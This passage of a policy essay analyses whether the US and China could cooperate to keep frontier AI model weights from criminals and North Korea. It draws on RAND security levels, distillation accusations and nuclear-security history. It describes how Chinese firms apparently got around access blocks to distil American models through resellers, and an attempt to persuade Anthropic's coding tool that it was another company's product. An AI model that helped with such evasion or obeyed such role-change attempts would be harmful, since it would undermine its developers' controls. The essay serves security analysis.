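China has good reasons not to want North Korea to have frontier weights. North Korean attacks have hurt it before. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which North Korean hackers built around a leaked American hacking tool, infected over 300,000 computers in more than 150 countries and disrupted universities and petrol stations in China. More recently, North Korean IT workers used false identities to get jobs with a Chinese regional hospital network, and the hacking group CryptoCore targeted staff at Chinese companies. A stronger model would make such attacks worse, and it might also make Pyongyang less dependent on Beijing. If North Korea used one to attack South Korean power stations, China could face a war on its border.

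The case against is that China has felt this way about North Korea's nuclear weapons for decades and has never used its full leverage to stop them. It has usually been more afraid that the North Korean government would collapse, which could send refugees into China and bring American troops closer to its border. The two countries have had a defense treaty since 1961, and in September 2025 Kim Jong Un stood near Xi at a military parade in Beijing. Since China has tolerated North Korea's nuclear weapons, it would probably also tolerate North Korea having a copy of Claude, and it might even see a chance to get a copy for itself.

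As far as anyone knows, North Korea doesn't yet have frontier model weights, and its government doesn't rely on them for money or protection as it does on stolen cryptocurrency and the bomb. China could therefore privately warn Pyongyang to leave AI labs alone without putting the regime at risk. Enforcing the warning well enough to make theft much harder would require China to expel the IT workers and shut down the brokers, which would cut into the income that helps keep the regime going.

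Beijing probably prefers that North Korea not get frontier weights, but the preference seems too weak to rely on. The United States would be unwise to count on Chinese help against North Korea just because China had signed a statement about rogue actors.

### What China could do to show common ground

The best test would be a case with no Chinese victims in which action would hurt North Korea. The Binance theft may be one. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually sells its loot to Chinese money launderers almost immediately. The launderers then bear the risk that someone freezes it.

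These launderers are ordinary criminals, so Chinese police could arrest them without accusing North Korea of anything. North Korea would already have its share of the Binance money, but the next launderer would probably demand a bigger cut. If China also helped return some of the money, that would be strong evidence of common ground.

An easier step would be for China to answer the letters. It could say, even privately, what it has done about the brokers and front companies that other governments have named. Some of those people may have committed no crime that Chinese police would pursue, but after years of apparent silence it is hard to tell whether China is reluctant to act or lacks evidence.

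China could also send home the remaining IT workers. Outsiders could roughly check this, because MSMT's members try to count them. But a fall in the number wouldn't prove the work had stopped, since workers can move to Russia or do the same jobs from Pyongyang. MSMT says a Chinese state-owned company, China Unicom, has helped improve North Korea's internet service, which makes working from North Korea easier. Expulsions would show little if China kept improving that service.

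The clearest sign that China treats North Korea as a rogue actor on model weights would be a warning. If Chinese intelligence learned that North Koreans in Shenyang were trying to get into an American lab and told Washington in time, China would be giving up a possible copy of the weights to keep them from its neighbor. American officials would know about the warning, though the public might never hear of it.

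Beijing could do all of this without calling North Korea a rogue actor. The two governments could agree to stop people on their own soil from stealing weights for any organization the UN Security Council has sanctioned. That would cover North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau and the groups on the Council's separate list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Neither government would have to accept a list drawn up by the other. The agreement would still depend on China enforcing rules it has often not enforced, and would not cover hackers working from Pyongyang or Vladivostok.

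## States as both guardians and thieves of AI models

The third premise of the case for cooperation is that each country gains more from the other's better security than it loses because its own spies can steal less. That loss depends on how much they steal now, which neither government publishes. The public record consists mainly of accusations, one American trial and some leaked NSA documents, and very little of it concerns model weights.

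### The September 2026 accusations

The NSA, CISA and FBI gave the fullest statement of the American case in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory released on September 8, 2026. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, alleging that the companies collected billions of tokens of output from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by late 2024, and trained their own models on that output.

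Some American labs block users in China. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies got around this through "transfer stations", gray-market resellers that pass requests on and hide their origin. The companies also spread their requests over several providers and switched automatically when one blocked them. They often wanted the model's step-by-step reasoning as well as its answers, because the reasoning is useful for training. MiniMax also tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product.

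The agencies list the models each company used and the skills it was after, which suggests that somebody has seen a lot of the traffic. But some of the dates conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before either American model came out. The agencies may mean a later update to V3, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not come out until late September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

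They also say Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, and switched it off for part of that time. Moonshot could have used the data in the last stages of training, but it can't have built most of the model that way.

The claim about the Chinese government is more cautious. The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they give no evidence for this in their summary. Awareness is much less than control, and would put the companies under "tolerated" on the scale for contract hackers.

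China's commerce ministry rejected the charges the next day as groundless and without legal basis (相, 2026, *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, also rejected the accusations but said she had not read the reports (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*).

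The commerce ministry has a point about the technique, which the agencies themselves call legitimate. The ministry can also fairly ask which law the companies broke, since the agencies mostly complain about violated terms of use. But the comparison with American companies is weak because anyone may download an open Chinese model, so an American company doesn't need fake accounts or hidden resellers to learn from it.

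### Distillation reports from the AI companies

Much of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which has published several counts of exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the February figures. The June figures come from a letter to US senators that Constantin (2026) described in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The radio station WDEZ reported the latest figures.

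| When Anthropic made the claim | Accused | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba, April to June | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba, May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 on the busiest days |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. At the peak, the accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night, so software was almost certainly sending them. Outsiders can't tell from the rate whose software it was and have to rely on Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants tighter controls on chip sales to China.

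Other American labs have made similar reports. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the law and policy site Just Security. Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on Gemini, according to Lawfare. Since competing labs report the same thing and Beijing defends the practice, Chinese companies probably distilled American models on a large scale. The evidence that the Chinese state took part is much weaker.

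### The Linwei Ding case

A court has tested the evidence in one major case of AI theft. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models. The charges did not involve model weights.

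Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, then founded his own company and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He also applied to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he would help China achieve internationally competitive computing power.

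In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

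On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned his company and four entities connected with a Chinese startup investor, MiraclePlus. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

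Unless the appeal succeeds, the case establishes that an insider stole trade secrets, but not that China sent him. The talent program suggests how a government can benefit from theft without ordering it, because the program rewards people for bringing home expertise and the officials who run it may not ask where they got it.

### American spying on Chinese technology companies

The best evidence of American spying comes from the NSA's own files. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel reported, from documents Edward Snowden leaked, that the NSA had broken into the network of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in an operation called Shotgiant. It copied internal emails and the source code of some products. The NSA wanted to know whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and how to spy on other countries through the Huawei equipment they bought. US officials did not deny the operation,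 but said the United States does not pass what it collects to American companies to help them compete.

China has made many later accusations, usually with less evidence. In December 2024 its national computer emergency center, CNCERT, said that US intelligence had stolen trade secrets from an institute that designs advanced materials and from a large energy and digital technology company. It later published brief technical reports, arguing in part that the attackers worked mostly during the American daytime and took American holidays off. This pattern is a reasonable clue, but an attacker could fake it, and CNCERT did not name the victims. When hackers disrupted DeepSeek's service in January 2025, Chinese state media quoted a security expert who had traced the attacks to American internet addresses. This is even weaker evidence, because hackers routinely work through other people's computers.

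No public evidence shows that the NSA has stolen a Chinese lab's weights, or that Chinese intelligence has stolen an American lab's. Either side would try to keep such a theft secret, so the lack of evidence is a poor guide to whether one has happened. The NSA has less reason to steal weights than Chinese intelligence does, because anyone can download most of the leading Chinese models. It would probably still want closed and unreleased models, and any that the Chinese military uses.

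American officials have long distinguished spying for national security, which they consider normal, from stealing secrets to help companies. China accepted a version of this distinction in a 2015 pledge. But frontier weights are hard to classify this way, because the same file is both a company's main product and a tool an army could use for hacking.

### How a state's theft can arm a gang

Each government wants to protect its own labs' weights and would like a copy of the other's. The US government would most like to keep a new American model's weights from everyone abroad, while the Chinese government would most like to have a copy. For a closed Chinese model, these preferences are reversed. In both cases, neither government wants a ransomware gang to have the weights.

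In principle, the United States and China could keep stealing each other's AI models and still cooperate against gangs, but each stolen copy gives gangs another place to get the model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab has a 2 percent chance of losing a model's weights to criminals before open models catch up. Chinese intelligence then steals a copy and guards it just as well, which adds another 2 percent chance of a leak. The agency gives copies to an AI company, which has a 5 percent chance of losing them, and to a contractor, which has a 10 percent chance. If these risks are independent, the chance that criminals get the weights from at least one of the four is about 18 percent, nine times the lab's own risk. More than half of that risk comes from the contractor, whose security the American lab cannot influence. If the United States stole Chinese weights, it would create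 the same kind of risk, as the thefts from L3Harris suggest.

Even the strongest intelligence agencies lose secret files. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the files. In April 2017 they released EternalBlue, which exploited a Windows flaw to take over computers across a network without the user doing anything.

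Four weeks later, the North Korean ransomware WannaCry used that tool, EternalBlue, to copy itself from machine to machine, encrypting files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, and its other victims included the American delivery company FedEx and Chinese universities and petrol stations. In June 2017 Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack that the White House later said had caused more than $10 billion in damage. Within three months of the leak, two of America's adversaries had used an American tool to cause damage around the world.

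The NSA wrote EternalBlue itself, so the case shows only that a top agency can fail to keep a dangerous file. Stolen weights also differ from hacking tools because they are much bigger and can stay on one isolated network. To use a hacking tool, an agency has to send it to other people's computers, where someone may catch it. The security company Symantec found that a Chinese group was using versions of NSA tools at least a year before EternalBlue leaked. The group had probably captured them during an American attack.

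The size of model weights is not much protection against an insider, though. In 2016 a CIA employee took a collection of the agency's hacking tools, which WikiLeaks published the next year. The CIA's internal review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, so the agency may have lost more data than a set of frontier weights contains. The reviewers wrote that if he had given the data to a foreign state instead of publishing it, the CIA might still not have known.

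A state that stole a model would also find it awkward to warn anyone that its copy had leaked. After the NSA learned that it had lost EternalBlue, it reportedly told Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. Many victims of WannaCry hadn't installed the fix. If Chinese intelligence lost a stolen copy of Claude and warned the United States, it would have to explain how it knew about the leak. It could just say that it had seen the weights for sale, which would still be a useful warning, but American investigators would immediately ask where the copy came from. Many officials would prefer to say nothing and hope that the Americans blamed the lab. The two governments are therefore least likely to use their new incident channel to report this kind of leak.

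### Is trust necessary?

One objection is that governments that steal from each other can't work together on security. If China warns an American lab about a gang, the warning might be a trick to learn how the lab detects intruders. If the United States recommends a security program, Chinese engineers will look for a back door in it, with good reason after Shotgiant. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, said of the AI talks that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also reported the opposite view from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who said that an alert system for AI incidents does not require strategic trust, only that both sides acknowledge their shared vulnerabilities.

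History mostly supports Sun. Around 1980 the United States and China set up listening stations in Xinjiang, in western China, to monitor Soviet missile tests. The Americans supplied the equipment, Chinese technicians ran it, and the two countries shared the results. By then a CIA translator, Larry Wu-Tai Chin, had been passing American secrets to Beijing for decades. The stations reportedly kept running after the FBI arrested him in 1985. The two governments didn't trust each other, but both wanted to know what Soviet missiles could do.

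Spying can even make an agreement possible. In their 1972 treaty on missile defenses, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance, so neither had to rely on the other's word.

But a spy who copies model weights gets a working model, whereas photographing a missile silo from a satellite doesn't give a country the missile. AI espionage therefore does more damage to the victim than most Cold War spying did, and gives the thief more reason to continue. The shared interest may also be weaker than it was in 1980, when China saw the Soviet Union as its main enemy. Today Washington and Beijing probably worry more about each other than about terrorists with AI.

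The events of September 2026 suggest that espionage charges need not end the talks. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but offered in the same statement to discuss AI with the United States. Twelve days after the advisory, Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the AI dialogue would continue. But agreeing to keep talking is easy. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the question is whether the two sides would use an alert system effectively. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and couldn't.

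How much trust the two sides need depends on what they want to do. If China tells an American lab that a gang has one of its employees' passwords, the lab can change the password and check its own records even if it distrusts Chinese intelligence. Installing Chinese security software on the systems that hold its weights would require far more trust, and no American lab is likely to do that.

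## Why security against terrorists also hinders a rival's spies

If the United States helped a Chinese lab keep out ransomware gangs, American spies would probably find it harder to steal from the lab too. Gangs and intelligence agencies can both use about thirty of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND listed, so a lab that blocks one of those usually hinders both. The third premise of the case for cooperation therefore depends on how much of its ability to spy a state would lose for a given gain in safety.

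### Five protections and the attackers they stop

For RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, experts estimated how likely a single operation by each class of attacker is to succeed with each method. The table shows five of the methods. The estimates in the first four rows are for an average technology company with only basic security. Those in the last row are for a target that already has the tamper-resistant hardware.

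| Method | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a less secure copy | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Widening access after getting in | 40–60% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | Up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Breaking tamper-resistant hardware | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

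These are rough averages from 2024, and the experts disagreed a lot about bribery, planted employees and physical attacks. Still, gangs and states clearly have much in common as thieves, and they differ most in the last two rows.

The simplest protection is to keep fewer copies of the weights. In 2025 Thiergart said that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops. At SL3, RAND would have labs keep them in a few central locations and let at most 20 people make new copies. This should stop most OC2 attackers, who are looking for an easy target. It forces an OC3 gang to attack the best-guarded systems. An OC4 or OC5 operation loses an easy route but can probably still attack the remaining copies.

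Limits on outgoing data work against almost anyone who has to steal the weights over a network. One of RAND's options for SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights but caps total output at less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, so leaking the whole file would take over a century. A thief could shrink the weights or take only the most useful part, so RAND advises labs to treat the file as at least ten times smaller than it is. Even then, the theft would take a decade. This should stop OC3 attackers and many OC4 ones. A state might be able to disable a limit that exists only in software, so at SL4 RAND recommends building it into the hardware, for example by using cables that can't carry much data.

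The experts argued heatedly about these limits, and some thought them useless or too disruptive. The limits are awkward for a popular model. A model that writes a trillion tokens a day for its customers produces about four terabytes of text, which is more data than its weights contain.

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware that runs only approved code. Anthropic has described how a company could use it to protect both its customers' data and its model. An intruder who takes over the server, or a corrupt administrator, would get only an encrypted file. If confidential computing works as intended, it stops OC3 attackers and many OC4 ones. The most capable states might still break into the chip itself. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection,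 and chip companies don't promise to stop physical attacks.

Staff vetting can stop a gang from bribing an employee who has gambling debts, or catch an applicant with a false identity. It works less well against OC4 and especially OC5, because a major intelligence agency can recruit someone whose background is genuine. Vetting is also the easiest of the five protections to aim at a particular country. The SL5 standard would require employees in sensitive jobs to report their foreign contacts, which would hinder a foreign intelligence agency more than a gang. But the standard acknowledges that private companies may be unable to vet people well enough without government help.

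Under a two-person rule, nobody can copy the weights or change the code that guards them without a colleague's approval. This stops a lone insider or a hacker with one stolen account, so it protects against much of the OC3 threat. A state is more likely to control several employees' computers at once and approve its own request. At SL4, RAND would therefore add a wait of at least 24 hours before a code change takes effect, so that an attacker can't propose and approve it overnight. Even that won't help if the approvers don't understand what they are approving, as happened at Bybit.

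### Why a state might like SL3 and dislike SL5

SL3 should keep out most gangs, but it would stop only the easiest operations by a great power's spies. A Chinese lab at SL3 would therefore be safer from gangs and only somewhat harder for the United States to spy on, and the same would be true of an American lab and Chinese spies.

SL5 is meant to keep out a state's spies as well as terrorists, so a state might welcome SL3 at its rival's labs but dislike SL5. This assumes RAND's levels are roughly right. If SL3 keeps everyone out, as some of the experts believed, a state might dislike SL3 too.

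### What SL5 demands

The SL5 standard is a first draft, dated March 2026, from a nonprofit task force that worked with security staff from frontier labs. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

A lab at SL5 would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", even more isolated parts of that network, each inside a single facility. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run there, so researchers couldn't quickly try out an idea on the model. Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave. To move more than that, staff would have to carry encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

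The buildings would follow the rules American intelligence agencies use for rooms where they handle secrets. They would normally have no windows, and nobody could bring in a wireless device. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times. Spies can get information from the radio waves computers give off, so the racks holding the weights would need shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that current standards rarely call for enough of this protection outside classified sites.

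A gang is very unlikely to steal weights by listening to radio waves. RAND's experts gave an OC3 group at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding with this kind of attack, even against an ordinary company. Much of the extra money spent on SL5 therefore protects against states. IFP, an American think tank, expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

RAND has become more optimistic about SL5 since 2024. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could already build SL5 centers with proven technology. But these centers would run only finished models, and their fixed software and limited connections would make them unsuitable for most customers.

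### A calculation of the net gain

Suppose State A is deciding whether to help State B protect its labs. A should help if the expected harm it avoids is greater than the value of the spying it loses plus the cost of what it reveals:

(p₀ − p₁) × D > (s₀ − s₁) × V + R

Here p₀ and p₁ are the chances that criminals steal B's weights in a given year, without and with A's help. D is the harm to A if they succeed, counting only what they could do before an open model matched the stolen one. s₀ and s₁ are the corresponding chances that A's own spies steal the weights, V is what a copy is worth to A, and R is the harm to A from revealing information about its own defenses. If B would have made the same improvements alone, p₀ equals p₁ and A gains nothing by helping.

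As an example with invented numbers, suppose D is 100 and V is 20. B's labs are now at SL2, where criminals have a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights and A's spies have an 80 percent chance.

| | A helps B reach SL3 | A helps B reach SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals' chance falls to | 2% | 1% |
| Harm avoided | 8 | 9 |
| Spies' chance falls to | 70% | 10% |
| Spying lost | 2 | 14 |
| Cost of what A reveals | 1 | 5 |
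| **Net gain to A** | **+5** | **−10** |

Country A should help its rival reach security level 3 (SL3) but not SL5. SL3 already stops most of the criminals, so moving up to SL5 would avoid only 1 more unit of harm, while A's loss from reduced spying would grow from 2 units to 14.

If the harm is greater, helping with SL5 also becomes worthwhile, but helping with SL3 may still be better. At a harm of 300, A gains 8 from SL5 and 21 from SL3. SL5 is better only if the harm exceeds 1,600. An official who argued for SL5 just because its benefits exceeded its costs would be making a mistake, since SL3 would do almost as much good at a lower cost.

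### If criminals had the skills of state hackers

The numbers change a lot if AI gives criminals the skills of state hackers. That probably hasn't happened yet, but IFP expects AI to keep strengthening attackers with few resources. Suppose criminals' chance of success rises to 30 percent at SL2 and 25 percent at SL3, and stays at 1 percent at SL5. The table compares A's net gain in the two situations.

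| Harm to A | SL3, today's criminals | SL5, today's criminals | SL3, skilled criminals | SL5, skilled criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +1 | −14.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| 100 | +5 | −10 | +2 | +10 |
| 300 | +21 | +8 | +12 | +68 |
| 2,000 | +157 | +161 | +97 | +561 |

With more skilled criminals and a harm of 100, A should prefer to help B reach SL5, even though it would lose most of its spying, because SL3 no longer keeps many criminals out. But more skilled criminals don't always make cooperation more attractive. At a harm of 50, A used to gain slightly from helping with SL3, and now it loses by helping with either level. SL5 would still keep criminals out, but A would lose more from reduced spying than it would gain from the protection.

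The example leaves out SL4, which might be the best compromise. SL4 should stop criminals with OC4 skills, but a great power could still get in with one of its few OC5 operations. The example also assumes the spies' chances of success stay fixed, although they would have the same AI tools as the criminals. If A's spies could still get past SL5 fairly often, A would have less reason to oppose it.

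The real values are unknown, and the two governments may disagree about them. A government that thinks terrorists with AI are a remote danger will set D low and may reject even SL3. One that expects AI to decide a future war will set V very high. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that an argument for basic security at a rival's labs does not automatically justify the strongest security.

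### Does advice give away too much?

One objection is that when a state advises its rival on security, it also reveals how its own labs protect themselves. The rival's spies could study the advice to find gaps in those labs' defenses.

At SL3 this is a fairly small problem because much of the advice is already public. RAND's list of measures is free to download. In July, NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, held a workshop where speakers from RAND and the SL5 Task Force presented standards for SL3 and SL5. That month NIST also invited comments on a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which sets out threats to AI data centers and gaps in their security. Chinese engineers can read all of this as easily as American ones. A government that wants to help its rival can publish good general advice without disclosing which measures its own labs have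 adopted.

This reply is weaker for the higher levels. RAND recommends that labs keep important details of their defenses secret from SL4 up. IFP notes that the US government has held back some of its technology for making hardware tamper-resistant. Washington seems unlikely to give China something that it hesitates to share with American companies. R is therefore higher for SL5 in the example.

The receiving state worries instead that the advice contains a deliberate weakness. This has probably happened before. In 2006 NIST published a method for generating the random numbers used in encryption, and the NSA is widely believed to have planted a back door in it. Two Microsoft cryptographers pointed out the possible back door in 2007, but NIST didn't advise against the method until 2013, after the Snowden leaks.

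Chinese engineers would therefore be right to check American advice carefully, and they could, because the advice is text that outsiders can study too. It would be hard to hide a back door in a recommendation to keep fewer copies of the weights. Equipment is much harder to check. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government discourage American data centers from using Chinese components, and China has similar reasons to avoid American ones. The two governments should probably start by exchanging advice and leave equipment until much later.

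### The leader has more to guard

The bargain is also uneven. American labs have the most capable models, so the United States has more to protect and less to steal. If both countries improve their security equally, China's spies lose more than America's.

Suppose a copy of an American model is worth 60 to China, while a copy of a Chinese model is worth only 5 to the United States, which can already download most Chinese models. Suppose also that the harm to China from a criminal theft at an American lab would be 100, while the harm to the United States from one at a Chinese lab would be 40, because the stolen model would be less capable. With the other numbers from the first example, China gains 1 by helping American labs reach SL3, and the United States gains 1.7 by helping Chinese labs do the same. At SL5, China loses 38 and the United States loses 4.9.

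So an uneven bargain can still benefit both sides at SL3, but China gains only if it values a copy of an American model at less than 70. Chinese officials who see catching up as a matter of national survival might well value a copy more highly, in which case China would lose by helping.

However, American labs don't need China's permission to improve their security, and they are already trying to. China will lose much of its ability to spy on them whether or not it cooperates, so cooperation would cause little of that loss. China could help most by warning American labs about particular thieves on its territory. Such a warning might stop a gang in Chengdu without making Chinese spying any harder. Warnings therefore suit the weaker side better than general help with security does.

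The United States would lose little of its ability to spy on Chinese labs by giving them basic security advice, and it would gain most from advising the labs that don't release the weights of their dangerous models.

### Security can hide a rival's progress

A last objection is that better security keeps a government from seeing how far its rival has advanced. If American intelligence could no longer see into Chinese labs, officials might assume the worst and push American labs to go faster. Chinese officials might do the same. Spying can reassure a government when it shows that the rival is further behind than feared.

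Protecting weights conceals less than this suggests, because a government doesn't need a copy of a model to learn roughly how good it is. It can test released models, count chips and talk to people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that a lab can protect its weights at one security level and its research techniques at a lower one. A lab could therefore keep its weights from gangs without hiding everything else.

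The objection is much stronger against SL5. The standard covers research, software and the models' outputs as well as the weights, and it is mainly useful to labs close to fully automating AI research. A rival would especially want to know about that kind of progress, and the lab might not release the models involved. The two governments could reduce the uncertainty by exchanging test results for their unreleased models. This wouldn't require access to the weights, but neither side could easily tell whether the other had left out its best model.

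## How nuclear rivals cooperated against nuclear terrorism

The fourth premise of the case for cooperation is that the two countries can help each other guard model weights without making themselves more vulnerable. People who believe this usually cite past cooperation on nuclear security. For about twenty years, American engineers helped Russia protect warheads and uranium from thieves, and they did similar work with China on a smaller scale.

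### American help for Russia's nuclear stockpile

In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was breaking up, and American officials didn't know who would end up controlling its nuclear weapons. That November, Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to help the Soviets transport, store and destroy the weapons.

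The Nunn–Lugar program began as an emergency measure and ran for more than two decades. The Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* traces how its purpose changed. By the mid-1990s, experts were telling Congress that terrorists might get material from Russia's poorly guarded sites. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, that risk became a central argument for the program.

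Terrorists can't realistically make the highly enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, because that takes a large industrial plant. They would have to steal it or buy it from a thief. The Soviet Union relied on guards, fences and the secret police to prevent theft, and kept poor records of how much material each site held. In 1992 an engineer at the Luch institute near Moscow took home about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium over several months, a few dozen grams at a time. He stayed within the plant's allowance for processing losses, so nobody noticed. Police caught him by accident while arresting his neighbors for stealing batteries.

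American and Russian specialists worked through more than 200 buildings to fix such problems. They bricked up windows, installed radiation detectors at the exits, and measured and sealed containers so that staff could tell if anything was missing. Between the 1993 and 2014 fiscal years, Congress gave the Department of Energy about $6.4 billion for this kind of work in Russia and elsewhere, or almost $300 million a year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the department also helped Russia shut down its plutonium-production reactors. Other money went to former weapons scientists who might have sold their knowledge. According to DTRA (2022), the Pentagon agency that ran much of Nunn–Lugar, about $1.5 billion went through the International Science and Technology Center, which paid these scientists to do civilian research.

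By May 2013 the program had helped deactivate 7,616 of the roughly 13,300 warheads that existed in the former Soviet Union around 1994, according to DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all of theirs. These figures mostly measure disarmament, some of which Russia already owed under arms control treaties. The scorecard also lists two efforts that bear more directly on theft. The program improved security at 24 warhead storage sites and supported 616 train shipments of warheads.

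Nobody can work out how many thefts this prevented. But Harvard's Belfer Center judged Russian nuclear security "dramatically better" than in the 1990s, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has obtained enough material for a bomb.

The United States and Russia spied on each other throughout their nuclear security cooperation. The FBI arrested Aldrich Ames of the CIA in 1994 and one of its own agents, Robert Hanssen, in 2001. Both had sold secrets to Moscow for years. After Ames's arrest, some members of Congress wanted to cut aid to Russia, but the cooperation continued.

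### Why Russia stopped accepting help

The agreement behind the Pentagon's part of the work expired in June 2013. The United States and Russia had signed it in 1992, when Russia couldn't afford to secure its own weapons. By 2012 Russia could afford it, and its officials no longer wanted American contractors inside sensitive military sites, according to the Congressional Research Service. A narrower replacement let the Energy Department keep working with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, but the Russian defense ministry dropped out.

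After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States cut off cooperation on nuclear energy, and that December Russian officials told the Americans that joint work at Rosatom's sites would end. The same month, Congress withheld the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for securing nuclear material in Russia (Reif, 2015, *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends*). Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, told The World (2015) that it was "no longer politically sustainable" for Russia to present itself as a weak country that needed American help. Rosatom said it was ready to resume cooperation, but "strictly on the basis of equality, mutual benefit, and respect".

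The halt did less damage than it would have ten years earlier. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, noted that the two countries had already installed almost all of the planned major equipment. Russia also promised to pay for the remaining work itself. But Bunn's *The Real Nuclear Nightmare When It Comes to U.S.-Russian Ties* lists among the losses joint work on stopping theft by insiders and on accounting that would quickly reveal a theft. AI labs have the same two problems, and solving them takes years of practice rather than a single delivery of equipment.

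American funding was part of the trouble, because American officials wanted to see what taxpayers' money had bought, which required entering Russian sites. A country that pays for its own site security does not have to give foreigners that access.

### Agreements among many countries

Russia and the United States also worked together as equals. In July 2006, Presidents Bush and Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a voluntary partnership that their governments co-chaired. It grew to 89 countries, including China. Members held exercises and compared methods for detecting smuggled material, tracing it to its source and responding to an attack, but they didn't have to admit inspectors. The initiative continued after Russia ended the work at Rosatom's sites and stopped only after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Equality probably helped it last, but it also required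 much less of its members, since it didn't guard any material itself.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 sets stricter requirements, but no penalty for doing too little to meet them. The Council passed it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. It requires every country to outlaw helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Countries must also guard and track the materials used to make these weapons, and control exports of those materials. China voted for the resolution after the United States removed an explicit call for countries to intercept suspicious shipments. A committee collects reports on what each country has done.

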